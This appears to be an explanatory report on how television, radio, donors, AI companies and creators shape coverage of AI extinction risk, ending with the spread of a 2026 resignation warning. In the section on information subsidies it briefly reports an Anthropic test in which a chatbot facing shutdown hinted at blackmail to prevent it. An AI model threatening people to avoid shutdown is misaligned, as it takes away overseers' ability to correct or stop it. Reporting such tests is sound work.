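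Schnidman and Blochowicz, in *Media Bias and Business Models*, study political coverage in general. They expect newspapers that depend on subscriptions to lean towards their subscribers' politics, and those that depend on advertising to be less partisan. But *The Impact of Advertising on Media Bias* (2013) shows that, in theory, adding advertising to subscription income can either push outlets further apart politically or bring them closer together. They move further apart when advertisers want to reach such different readers that each advertiser buys space in only one outlet.

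Zitron's review of 2025, which picks out 11 free pieces and six premium ones from his newsletter, allows a small comparison. All the premium pieces are about AI companies' costs or finances, and one draws on internal documents from an infrastructure provider. The free pieces include plenty of financial analysis too, along with "Make Fun Of Them", in which he calls for mocking technology executives, and a guide to arguing with AI enthusiasts. He is equally hostile to the industry in both groups, and paying readers mainly get more research.

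## Which AI stories suit television and radio news?

AI stories suit television and radio news when they happened that day, come with good pictures or sound, and take only a couple of minutes to tell. A warning that AI may eventually kill everyone suits these programs much less than a fraud with a victim on camera, unless somebody ties the warning to an event. There is very little direct evidence about how broadcasters cover AI, so most of this is inferred from how they work and how they have covered other risks.

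Suppose the producer of an evening newscast can choose from three AI stories. A researcher says there is a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction within 20 years. A grandmother has lost her savings to a caller who used AI to copy her grandson's voice. And a computer scientist says talk of extinction is nonsense.

### Fixed airtime

A website can add an article without removing another, but a half-hour newscast has to cut or shorten something to fit a new story. In *No News Is Good News?*, Gaebler, Westwood and colleagues used language models to classify nearly a million segments from the evening news on ABC, CBS and NBC, the three big American commercial networks. By 2019, commercials took up almost 9 of the 30 minutes. National political issues got about 10 minutes, half as much as in 1969. Donald Trump's impeachment averaged around four minutes a night in 2019, and mass shootings,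 the next biggest issue, averaged just over one.

In a one-minute slot, the researcher would have about 150 words to explain how software could kill people, where the 10% comes from and why other experts disagree. The grandmother's story needs much less explanation. The sceptic can say "nonsense" in a second, but explaining why takes as long as giving the warning.

Climate change is a useful comparison because it is also a slow risk. Media Matters' *How broadcast TV networks covered climate change in 2025* (2026), a count by a progressive watchdog, found 8 hours and 25 minutes of coverage on the same three networks that year. Segments averaged two and a half minutes, and each network averaged about 28 seconds of coverage a day. Coverage fell 35% from 2024, and the networks gave disasters priority over sustained reporting.

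Cable news channels have far more time to fill than the broadcast networks. They gave the COP30 climate summit just over three hours, compared with two minutes on the networks, according to Media Matters. But the extra airtime doesn't always go to slow risks. Media Matters' *How national TV news networks covered Earth Day in 2026* (2026) found 15 minutes of coverage across three cable channels, less than half the broadcast networks' 33.

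### An event, a picture and a guest

A producer also needs a reason to run a story today. The researcher's 10% estimate was just as newsworthy last week, so it usually gets on air only when somebody publishes a report, testifies or resigns. (CNN and Fox both ran interviews about the warning that spread widely in September 2026.) The grandmother's story is easier to schedule because it happened on a particular date. The sceptic rarely has an event to offer, and mostly gets on air by responding to somebody else's warning.

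Television producers cannot film human extinction, so they use robots, server racks and clips from old films. Present harms are easier to film. In May 2025, NBC Nightly News reported on pollution from data centres near Black communities, according to Media Matters' *How broadcast TV news covered environmental justice in 2025*. A visible subject can get a lot of airtime even if it is trivial. *TV News Networks Waste Nearly 7 Hours* (2026), from the conservative watchdog NewsBusters, counted 411 minutes about algae in the Lincoln Memorial reflecting pool over nine days in June 2026. That is about four-fifths of the time the broadcast networks spent on climate in all of 2025, although the algae count also included two cable channels.

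Radio doesn't need pictures, so it suits abstract arguments better than television does. It also suits the grandmother's story, because listeners can hear the copied voice.

The choice of story also depends on who can appear that evening. The grandmother is hard to book because a reporter has to find her, check her story and persuade her to talk about an embarrassing loss. A sceptical professor with a webcam is much easier to book, as is a researcher who has just left an AI company and wants to be heard. A researcher who still works there may need permission.

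A live debate is cheaper still, since the guests provide most of the content. In a three-minute segment, two guests might each speak for a minute. "Will AI kill us all?" suits this format because guests can argue yes or no, whereas nobody will come on to defend the caller in the fraud story. Viewers may therefore hear the extinction warning more often in a debate than in a report, and the debate format gives sceptics airtime.

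### Media storms

These limits loosen when one subject takes over the news. Boydstun, Hardy and Walgrave, in *Two faces of media attention* (2014), defined a media storm as a sudden surge in coverage of an item that keeps attention high for a sustained period. Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues (2017), in *The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention*, give the numerical criteria, which apply to newspaper front pages:

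- Coverage rises by at least 150% in a week, to two and a half times its previous level.
- The subject takes up at least 20% of the front page.
- The surge lasts at least a week.

The second criterion is usually the hardest to meet. The New York Times ran about 54 front-page stories a week in their data, so a storm needed about 11. A subject that went from two stories one week to five the next would meet the first criterion but have less than half the stories needed for the second. The newspaper had 112 storms between 1996 and 2006, or about ten a year. The criterion has no standard version for television, but a fifth of the 21 minutes left in a newscast after commercials is about four minutes a night, roughly what the impeachment got.

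Media storms may occur because editors lower their threshold for what counts as news, an explanation described in *When it Rains, it Pours* (2023). A warning about a slow-developing danger that could not get on air by itself may then be covered as a follow-up. Storms can also affect politics. Walgrave and colleagues found that an extra front-page story was followed by a larger increase in congressional hearings on the subject during a storm than at other times.

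The GDELT Project's *Tracking Media Coverage Of OpenAI On TV News Over The Past Year* shows that the biggest burst of cable news about OpenAI in the period it covers came in November 2023, when the company's board forced out its chief executive, Sam Altman. That story had a date, a familiar face, a dispute and an uncertain ending. Altman was back within five days, so the burst may have been too short to count as a media storm.

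### Balance when experts disagree

Journalists often handle a dispute by giving each side equal time. If the evidence strongly favours one side, this creates false balance, which makes a settled question look open. The best-known studies of this are about climate change. In 2004, Maxwell and Jules Boykoff reported that 53% of a sample of articles from four leading American newspapers gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to global warming and the view that natural changes explained all of it. Maxwell Boykoff later found the same kind of balance in 70% of American television news segments from 1995 to 2004. Newspapers have largely stopped doing this. In 2021, McAllister and colleagues reported that 90% of a sample of articles published in five countries from 2005 to 2019 represented the science accurately.

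Critics could call the climate debates misleading because there was a scientific consensus to compare them with. AI experts have no such consensus about extinction. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 out of 100 experts put the chance below 1%, 50 put it between 1% and 20%, and 10 put it above 50%. A debate between the two ends would leave out the 50 experts in the middle, and a panel that represented all three groups in proportion would need ten guests. A presenter could describe the whole range in a sentence or two, which would be more accurate than a debate but would not fill a three-minute slot with argument.

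A debate also tends to reduce a probability to a yes or a no. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and someone who puts it at 1% both expect humanity to survive, and both may want more safety research, but on television they could easily appear as a believer and a denier.

Equal time doesn't guarantee equal impact either. In *Apocalypse Now?*, Fox News media analyst Kurtz (2025) discusses a New York Times essay in which the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio said he had lost sleep over the idea of an AI-made pathogen. The essay also quoted Meta's AI chief, who expected a new era of prosperity. Kurtz bets that readers will remember "the guy who can't sleep". This is only a guess about newspaper readers, but a frightened person is probably even more memorable on screen.

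### Bad news about COVID-19

Major American outlets can be much gloomier than other sources about the same danger. *Why Is All COVID-19 News Bad News?* (Sacerdote, Sehgal and Cook, 2020) used software trained on 200 articles that people had rated as strongly positive or negative to classify about 20,000 articles and television transcripts from January to July 2020. The software rated 91% of stories from major US outlets as negative, compared with 54% from major English-language outlets elsewhere and 65% from scientific journals. Adjusting for the length and date of the stories reduced the gap between American and foreign outlets from 37 percentage points to 25. Even while US cases were falling, major American outlets ran more than five times as many stories mentioning increases as decreases.

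The journal articles were all about vaccines, which weakens the comparison with journals. On vaccines alone, the study's estimates imply that about 69% of stories from major US outlets were negative, close to the journals' 65%. A simple count of negative words does show a large difference, with journals far below average and major US outlets above it.

Sacerdote and colleagues tested whether audiences wanted bad news by looking at The New York Times's most-read articles over about a month in September and October 2020. The share of negative words in popular COVID-19 stories was 1.5 standard deviations above the study's average, compared with 0.6 above it in other popular stories. They concluded that major outlets were responding to demand. But the newspaper's ordinary COVID-19 stories were also unusually negative, and a prominent place on the homepage can push a story onto the most-read list.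 In the Upworthy headline tests, where only the wording differed, negative words raised clicks only slightly. The COVID-19 study has no equivalent test for television viewers.

These results are also hard to apply to AI. During the pandemic, broadcasters had new figures every day, hospital footage and plenty of doctors to interview, but a warning about extinction gives them very little material of this kind.

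### What anyone has counted

The available counts of AI coverage on television mostly track the names of companies and products. Columbia Journalism Review's *How the media is covering ChatGPT* used the Internet Archive's television data to follow coverage in the first half of 2023. Business channels mentioned ChatGPT more than general cable news channels did, and CNN and Fox News mentioned it more than MSNBC. Both CNN and Fox covered ChatGPT's effects on education and jobs, and one Fox host called it a "woke superweapon".

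The GDELT Project's *OpenAI & ChatGPT Are Fading In The News* found that CNBC, a business channel, mentioned OpenAI and ChatGPT more than Bloomberg and Fox Business combined. This suggests television treated AI largely as a story for investors. By April 2024, OpenAI had mostly disappeared from television news, according to a one-sentence GDELT post, *OpenAI Has Faded From Television News* (2024).

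The GDELT Project's *A First Glimpse At A New Era In Data-Driven Journalism* reports a more recent test, which searched the onscreen text of CNN, Fox News and MS NOW (formerly MSNBC) from January 2025 to June 2026. AI was not among the subjects, but the test did show how much channels can differ. Text about the planned White House ballroom was on screen for more than 20 hours each on CNN and MS NOW, but only about six on Fox. These totals are preliminary and may include text-recognition errors.

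None of these counts shows how much airtime went to extinction, nearer harms or dismissal. Researchers could use such archives to work that out for each channel and year:

extinction share = minutes that mention both AI and extinction ÷ minutes that mention AI

Researchers could look for warnings about AI on CNN, Fox News and MSNBC by searching what people say in Stanford's Cable TV News Analyzer, which held more than 270,000 hours of video at its launch. They would still have to watch a sample of the results, because a search doesn't distinguish a warning from a joke about one.

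### Commercial and public broadcasters

Commercial cable channels earn money from advertising and from the fees cable companies pay to carry them. Public broadcasters depend on some mix of taxes, licence fees, sponsors and donations. Public broadcasters should find it easier to give a complicated warning enough time, because they run fewer commercials and face less pressure to win the ratings for every quarter of an hour.

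Commercial channels may also have more to gain from political anger. *Selling anger* (University of Colorado Boulder, 2025) describes a study of partisan cable coverage. It quotes one of the researchers, Garcia, who suspects that networks learned from social media that outrage attracts viewers, though the study did not test this. If Garcia is right, an AI story with a political enemy, such as a "woke" chatbot, would suit these channels better than a danger that threatens both parties equally.

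The COVID-19 study allows a small comparison because it included NPR, the non-profit American radio network. The table shows how much more likely each network's stories were to be negative than stories from the American sources that the researchers did not list separately.

| Network | Funding | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Fox | Commercial | +40 |
| CNN | Commercial | +39 |
| ABC | Commercial | +37 |
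| CBS | Commercial | +36 |
| MSNBC | Commercial | +28 |
| NPR | Non-profit | +26 |
| NBC | Commercial | +10 |

NPR was less negative than most of the commercial networks, but much closer to them than to ordinary American sources. The figures for MSNBC and NBC are uncertain by about ten points either way. One non-profit network's coverage of one disease is too little evidence to settle whether funding affects how negative coverage is.

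Public radio can use longer segments to explain competing views of AI. On September 18, 2026, On the Media, a weekly programme from the New York station WNYC, broadcast *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*. The host spent about 20 minutes with Joshua Rothman of The New Yorker, discussing one account of AI that maximises its power, another that minimises it, and how both could be mistaken. That is twice as long as a network newscast spent on all national political issues in 2019. The programme had one journalist explain both positions instead of asking an alarmed guest and a sceptic to argue.

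Still, the episode's description opens with researchers warning that AI "could kill us all", a line that would also suit cable news. The programme also covered the subject when it was already in the news. Sponsors and member donations fund WNYC, so it too has to attract and keep an audience. The interview's length may be due as much to the programme's weekly format as to its funding, since commercial podcasts give guests even longer.

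## Who supplies and sponsors AI risk stories?

AI companies, safety groups and wealthy donors all supply stories about AI risk or pay people to tell them. Their money affects which subjects reporters and creators have time to cover, but there is much less evidence that it changes what they conclude.

### Stories that arrive half-written

An information subsidy is ready-made material, such as a press release, report or interview, that makes a story cheaper to produce, which gives short-staffed newsrooms a reason to use it. Suppose a reporter costs a news site $400 a day and an AI story brings in $500 of advertising (both figures are invented). Investigating how a company tests its models for ten days would cost $4,000 and lose the site $3,500. Writing up someone else's report on the same subject in half a day would cost $200 and make a $300 profit. Whoever wrote the report has done most of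 the reporter's work and chosen the subject, the evidence and probably the first expert the reporter calls.

A research paper can serve the same purpose even if nobody wrote it for publicity. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, a Washington Post report from April 2026, describes an event in Berkeley, California, where campaigners discussed finding video ideas in research papers, including some by AI companies. One speaker, Drew Spartz, had made a YouTube video about a test at Anthropic in which a chatbot facing shutdown hinted that it might use blackmail to prevent it. The video did poorly until Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail buried in the paper. It then reached 10 million views. Anthropic did not choose the new title, and nobody knows how the video would have done under the old one.

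AI companies also employ people to supply stories directly to reporters. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic tripled its communications team over several years to about 80 people and was offering up to $400,000 a year for one senior post.

### Who gets quoted

The three-newspaper study by Vicsek and colleagues measured how an article's tone varied with its sources. The coders noted whether the people quoted had a stake in the AI product or system under discussion. This group included developers, vendors, and university researchers who were building the system.

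| People quoted | Articles | Mostly about benefits | Mostly about drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

Part of this pattern must come from the choice of story. An article about a new product will naturally quote its maker, and one about a scandal will quote critics, so the sources may not have caused the tone. Reporters could also add criticism of their own, which is why 38% of the New York Times articles that quoted only people with a stake were still mostly about drawbacks. At The Wall Street Journal, the figure was 7%.

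People from companies appeared in 155 of the 208 articles, while activists appeared in eight. Former employees appeared in 32, and 56% of those articles were mostly about drawbacks, compared with 30% of articles that quoted current company staff. A reporter who wants criticism from an insider therefore has good reason to call a former employee.

The newspapers in this sample hardly mentioned extinction, and the articles predate ChatGPT. Still, the people selling AI were associated with the most positive coverage, which doesn't fit well with the theory that the industry promotes itself through fear.

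### Is extinction a sales pitch?

In one version of that theory, warnings of catastrophe promote AI by making it sound powerful. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that a technology capable of ending civilisation must surely be able to handle your email. Serazio, a media professor at Boston College, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering trillion-dollar stock market listings and need to justify the enormous sums investors have put in. The essay responds to Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic with a warning that spread widely and insisted it was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio replies that a warning can be true and still work as advertising, "intentional or not".

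This argument does not depend on anyone's motives, so evidence of sincerity cannot refute it. Sales or investment figures could, but Serazio offers none. Serazio's study of more than 70 television commercials for AI does point against the argument, because it found themes such as efficiency and empowerment. When companies pay for airtime, they apparently prefer to promise help with everyday tasks, such as running a book club. A defender of the theory could answer that companies use commercials to reach customers and warnings to reach investors, who care more about how powerful the technology might become.

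The other version is about regulation. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares the AI industry with the tobacco industry. American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril, who works for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks AI executives found a better method, drawing attention away from present harms by talking about a much larger future one.

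The argument starts with American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021, which discussed proven risks such as discrimination but did not list the collapse of society. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them stopped work. By September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the language of extinction and praising the companies' voluntary rules. A few months later, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

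This is evidence about timing, and other things happened at the same time. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and a politician could have found it alarming without any help from a lobbyist. European governments also had economic reasons to want a weaker law. Kayser-Bril considers a secret plan unlikely and suggests that executives simply saw that the story worked. That is plausible, but it is much harder to prove than a meeting at the Plaza Hotel. (Whether talk of extinction distracts the public, as opposed to regulators, is a separate question that experiments can test.)

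Many people who warn of AI catastrophe, including university researchers and the staff of safety charities, have no AI product to sell. But two of the AI safety movement's most influential donors, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. They could gain financially if the public came to prefer a company with a reputation for caution, though this does not show that they donate for that reason.

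A further problem for the theory is that much of the industry treats the warnings as a nuisance. Political groups backed by Meta and by people at OpenAI call safety campaigners "doomers" and accuse them of holding back American progress. Anthropic has funded a group that asks for safety rules, which suggests that it is not trying to avoid regulation. Its opponents reply that the rules would favour Anthropic. Critics can find a selfish motive for either opposing or requesting regulation, so a company's position does not show why the company holds it.

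People can also sincerely hold beliefs that serve their company's interests. A company that benefits from seeming powerful and responsible will tend to hire and promote people who think AI is powerful and dangerous. Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave up $2 million to be free to criticise OpenAI, says safety campaigners are not sounding the alarm to help the AI companies. But he sees "a real risk" that many of them are too cosy with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them badly. If he is right, the companies would have more influence on the remedies campaigners propose than on their warnings.

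### Political money and paid posts

The largest sums often pay for messages that have nothing to do with AI. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video ad campaigns before the US midterm elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes rules it thinks would constrain AI, had received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. Public First Action, which wants safety rules, had received $40 million from Anthropic. Leading the Future's money paid for one ad that praised a Republican as a "MAGA warrior" and another that praised a Democrat for fighting back against MAGA. Ads from both networks often left AI out, so these totals are a poor measure of how much either side spends on stories about AI risk.

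Build American AI runs ads about AI. It is an offshoot of Leading the Future and promotes federal regulation in place of state laws, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). As a non-profit advocacy group, it does not have to name its donors, and it is unclear how much even Leading the Future has given. NOTUS, a Washington news site, seems to put the amount at $5 million, while Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* gives $500,000 by the end of 2025. By August 2026 the group had about $50 million in cash and was planning a pro-data-centre campaign, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026).

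Transformer also looked into the group's claim to have more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Google and Meta data showed the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on ads asking people for their contact details, or a little over $1 per supporter. The ads were about beating China and keeping jobs in America. Transformer has an interest of its own, since it belongs to the Tarbell Center, a charity that gets most of its money from donors who also fund AI safety work.

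Some pro-industry posts that look like ordinary opinions were probably paid for. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (2026) identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to share links to particular articles, in at least two dozen AI campaigns. The links passed through a tracking address that seems to belong to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays influencers for each click or sign-up. One post was labeled as an ad and named Build American AI, but most disclosed nothing. Urban Legend declined to comment. Model Republic inferred the payments without seeing any invoices, and it has ties to The Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of AI companies.

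If the inference is right, influencers published these posts because they were paid to, since they would have had no other reason to use the firm's tracking links. The money may not have changed anyone's opinion. Most of the posts did not discuss extinction. The most common themes were that Anthropic and OpenAI are too "woke" and that the Trump administration is right about selling chips to China. Only three of the promoted articles urged caution about AI.

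### Creators on both sides

Safety groups pay creators because few people watch the groups' own videos. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that everything on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British non-profit, drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration got 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that warns about advanced AI, has funded 30 content projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month.

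A fellowship in Berkeley is the clearest evidence that support changed what creators made. It required experienced creators to devote 60% of their output for eight weeks to AI's effects on society. Several had previously covered other subjects, such as climate change and romance novels, so most of their AI videos would probably not exist without the fellowship. But it did not require them to reach a particular conclusion, and videos about automation at work counted as much as videos about catastrophe. One fellow, Janet Oganah, mainly discusses AI and jobs.

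SciShow host Hank Green remained unconvinced after the sponsored episode, saying that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". He had interviewed critics of AI hype on his personal channel without a sponsor. An established creator with other income can risk disagreeing with a sponsor, and the sponsor may still be content, since Green's viewers heard the warning.

AI companies can easily outspend these groups. Plunkett's *AI Is So Inherently Popular That Companies Are Paying Influencers* summarises a CNBC report that Microsoft and Google have paid individual creators between $400,000 and $600,000 for partnerships lasting several months. One such deal would cover four to six months of the Future of Life Institute's planned spending. Favikon, an influencer marketing company, found that Anthropic had also sponsored 50 posts by 31 creators, but said the list might be incomplete.

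Company deals mostly promote products. In a Microsoft campaign that Fortune (2025) describes, a creator with 1.7 million followers asked the Copilot chatbot about dating, planning a trip and impostor syndrome. Such videos may make AI seem less risky by making it familiar, even though they never argue that it is safe. Familiarity with trains similarly limits the alarm after a crash. This effect of the videos is a guess, because view counts don't show whether viewers became less worried about extinction.

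### Donors who pay for reporters

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism provides newsrooms with free reporters by paying the salaries of fellows who spend several months covering AI at established outlets. It has received about $26 million since 2022, according to Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in a database of AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving, Moskovitz's philanthropy, supplied 89% of the money, Tallinn 8%, and the Future of Life Institute 1%.

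The centre is now funding whole projects as well. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*, reports that the first grant was $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video podcast from the American public radio network NPR with Kevin Roose and Casey Newton. NPR will get a separate $250,000. Podcasts typically charge $25 per thousand downloads for a host-read ad, so the $480,000 equals what one such ad would earn over 19.2 million downloads. The show can therefore start before it has an audience that advertisers want.

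Such funding led to a dispute in late 2025, after a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against non-profits that criticised it. According to Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter, not about the reporting. The Future of Life Institute, one of the non-profits in the story, was also a Tarbell funder. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* notes that NBC had disclosed this. Tarbell says that neither it nor its donors control what fellows write, and that it does not choose applicants for their ideology.

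The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a fierce attack on the centre, concedes that no public memo shows anyone giving orders to a reporter. It objects instead that donors decide which beats exist. This is largely true, but it is also true of most grant-funded journalism, including health and climate reporting. The NBC story was about how a company treated its critics, so it is weak evidence that the money produces stories about extinction.

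A better test would compare each fellow's articles with those that other reporters at the same outlet wrote about AI in the same months. If donors or the selection process influence the framing, and not only the amount of coverage, fellows would write about extinction more often than their colleagues do. Comparing the fellows' work before and after the fellowship would help separate the effect of the money from opinions the fellows already held.

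### Publishers with AI companies as partners

OpenAI has become the leading corporate supporter of American journalism. In *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, Tofel (2026) says the company has given US newsrooms $25 million in cash over the last few years, excluding some large one-off gifts. That is far more than Microsoft or Google has given. Tofel, who used to run the business side of the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, is wary of relying on OpenAI's money but does not think newsrooms should refuse corporate funding.

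Much of the money is for using AI, not for covering it. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024), half of the $10 million was cash and half was credit for AI tools. The first five news organisations each got $500,000 for a project that included hiring an AI specialist for two years. Newsrooms that build their work around a company's software may find it harder to give up the software than to turn down another year of funding.

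Licensing deals let AI companies use publishers' articles in return for money or technology. By January 2025, OpenAI had various ties with 19 publishers and journalism organisations, including the Associated Press and Le Monde, according to Nieman Lab (2025). It had also just agreed to fund four local newsrooms for Axios. *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (Axios, 2026) reports that The New York Times and eight newspapers owned by Alden Global Capital are suing over copyright. The article also discloses Axios's own agreement with OpenAI and says that Axios keeps its editorial independence.

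Disclosing a deal lets readers discount a story, but it does not show whether the deal affected it. Axios has kept reporting the spending plans of Build American AI, whose parent gets money from OpenAI's president. The Washington Post, another partner, disclosed its deal in the report about safety groups paying creators. Neither publisher appears to be following orders, but two examples cannot rule out subtler effects, such as an editor dropping a critical story before anyone writes it.

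Comparing an outlet's coverage before and after a deal would not be enough, because AI coverage as a whole became more negative in 2026. A researcher would have to subtract that general change:

effect of deal = change at outlets with a deal − change at outlets without one

Suppose negative stories rise from 20% to 25% of AI coverage at outlets with deals, and from 20% to 32% elsewhere. The outlets with deals have become more critical, yet the estimated effect of the deals is 5 − 12 = −7 percentage points. The comparison group would have to exclude publishers that are suing, since a lawsuit might make their coverage harsher. It would also help to check that coverage in the two groups was moving in the same direction before the deals, because publishers that already liked AI may have been more willing to sign.

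OpenAI went further in April 2026 and bought TBPN, a daily technology talk show. OpenAI (2026) promises that the show will keep choosing its own guests and making its own editorial decisions. But the show will sit in the company's strategy department under chief global affairs officer Chris Lehane, who has publicly blamed "doomer" rhetoric for an attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive. TBPN will also close its advertising business, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage*, which removes a source of outside income. A researcher could compare the show's guests and questions before and after the sale.

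### The price of a viewer's attention

Donors who pay for videos need some way to compare them. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, proposed a measure modelled on the work of GiveWell, which estimates how much good charities do per dollar. It starts with the time people spend watching and multiplies it by three weights:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

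Qa, the value of the audience, is 1 for a random sample of humanity and higher for people with more influence or useful skills. Qf measures how well the video conveys an important message, compared with the average video by Robert Miles, a well-known AI safety YouTuber. Qm measures how closely the message matches what the donor wants to say, from −1 to 1. Dividing the result by the cost of the videos gives a score per dollar.

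Miles's own channel is an example of the calculation. Abramovitch collected the views and lengths of the videos, assumed that people watched a third of each one, and got 31.6 million minutes. Miles had received about $300,000 in grants over three years, so Abramovitch assumed a cost of $100,000 a year for ten years, or $1 million, which gives 31.6 minutes per dollar. The audience weight is 12, fidelity is 1 because Miles's videos are the standard, and alignment also seems to be 1. The final score is 31.6 × 12, or about 379.

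Abramovitch estimated that a dollar spent promoting existing videos on YouTube buys about 8 minutes of viewing. Paying people the average world wage to watch would buy 10 minutes. Miles's channel yields three or four times as many minutes per dollar as these alternatives before weighting, and the rest of its advantage comes from its weight of 12.

That number rests on little evidence. Abramovitch asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers, and everyone mentioned Miles first. Three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. Abramovitch met about 46 of them at a San Francisco venue and a social event, and the other four worked in AI safety. The creator of The Inside View, a smaller channel, objected that Miles came to mind first because he had been making such videos the longest. Abramovitch replied that a small audience can be very valuable, and noted that trading firms pay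 heavily to advertise on niche mathematics channels.

The same creator complained that the estimate had undercounted viewing of The Inside View's TikTok clips by a factor of ten. The table uses the corrected viewing time and Abramovitch's cost figure, which includes unpaid work.

| | Robert Miles | The Inside View (TikTok) |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes watched | 31.6 million | 4.15 million |
| Cost | $1 million | $26,000 |
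| Minutes per dollar | 32 | 160 |
| Score with Abramovitch's weights (12 and 0.1) | 379 | 16 |
| Score if the TikTok weight is 1, as its creator proposed | 379 | 160 |

The TikTok clips do five times as well as Miles's videos without weights, but about 24 times worse with Abramovitch's weights. The TikTok creator first estimated the weight at 2, then halved it after another commenter doubted that people scrolling through a feed take in much. Abramovitch and Chen sensibly encourage readers to put in their own weights, but a ranking that can change this much mostly reflects its users' opinions. The two also had a stake in the subject. In the introduction to the newsletter version, *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Chen says that AI safety videos were among the most popular projects at Manifund, their funding platform, and that it might support more of them.

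Qm matters most for the content. An advertiser pays the same for a minute of alarm as for a minute of scepticism if the same people are watching. But the formula gives a weight of −1 to a video whose message is the exact opposite of the donor's, so a larger audience makes its score worse, however accurate the video is. A donor who followed the formula strictly would never fund it. The formula also counts a minute of viewing the same whether or not it changes the viewer's mind.

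## Why did one warning spread in September 2026 when earlier ones did not?

Jacob Coxon's warning probably spread because AI accidents that summer had already unsettled the public, and because it was blunt enough to repeat in one sentence. A senior colleague's agreement and some advance planning also helped. But small differences in how readily people share a post can greatly change how many people see it, so luck may have mattered as much as anything else.

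### Three resignations

Coxon, a 27-year-old who trained AI models, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He wrote on X that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Jan Leike had given a warning when he left OpenAI in May 2024, as had Mrinank Sharma when he left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026.

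*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares how many views their posts drew. The table also includes an essay about jobs by Matt Shumer, the head of an AI company. Its last column uses the count of 169 million that the blogger paddo (2026) gave in *I Agree With Jacob*, five days after Coxon's post.

| Post | Date | Views | Coxon's multiple at 100 million views | Coxon's multiple at 169 million views |
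|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, leaving OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million | 16 | 28 |
| Sharma, leaving Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million | 100 | 169 |
| Shumer, on jobs | February 2026 | 33 million | 3 | 5 |

Sharma's figure covers only the first 48 hours. Coxon's post had passed 150 million after about 44 hours (Forlini, 2026, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*), so the fairest comparison puts Coxon's figure at about 150 times Sharma's.

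A view means that a post appeared on someone's screen, and one person can account for several views. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, wrote that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people. If the average viewer saw them four times (an invented figure), 100 million views would mean 25 million people. A view also doesn't show that anyone read the post or believed it. Shumer's essay got about one like for every 620 views. The counts also leave out people who heard the warning on television. X may have changed since 2024 in ways that raise view counts, so the comparison with Leike is less reliable than the one with Sharma.

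Coxon's post named a cause, an outcome and a deadline. Leike's was worded quite differently, although Lichtenberg calls the two "nearly identical". Leike wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", which sounds like a complaint about management. Sharma warned more generally that "the world is in peril".

### From the Wall Street Journal to the White House

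The first station, in the 1988 framework's terms, was a newspaper, The Wall Street Journal. It published an exclusive about the resignation just before 8 p.m. Eastern time, according to The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet. Lambert reports that Coxon had arranged this beforehand. The Journal's editors therefore chose the story before anyone had seen the post, so the post's popularity online can't have been their reason.

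According to the timestamps encoded in X's post IDs, Coxon posted at 8:04 p.m. from an account he had hardly used. Jon Favreau, once a speechwriter for Barack Obama, replied "Concerning!" at 9:10. At 9:27 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". The investor Bill Ackman, who is on the other side of politics from Favreau, posted "Concerning." at 10:22. Gilmour (2026) collected such reactions in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher's Apocalyptic Warning That AI May 'Kill Us All' Sends Chills*. By early morning, Stanciuc (2026) had combined Coxon's accusation and Hubinger's reply in one story, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

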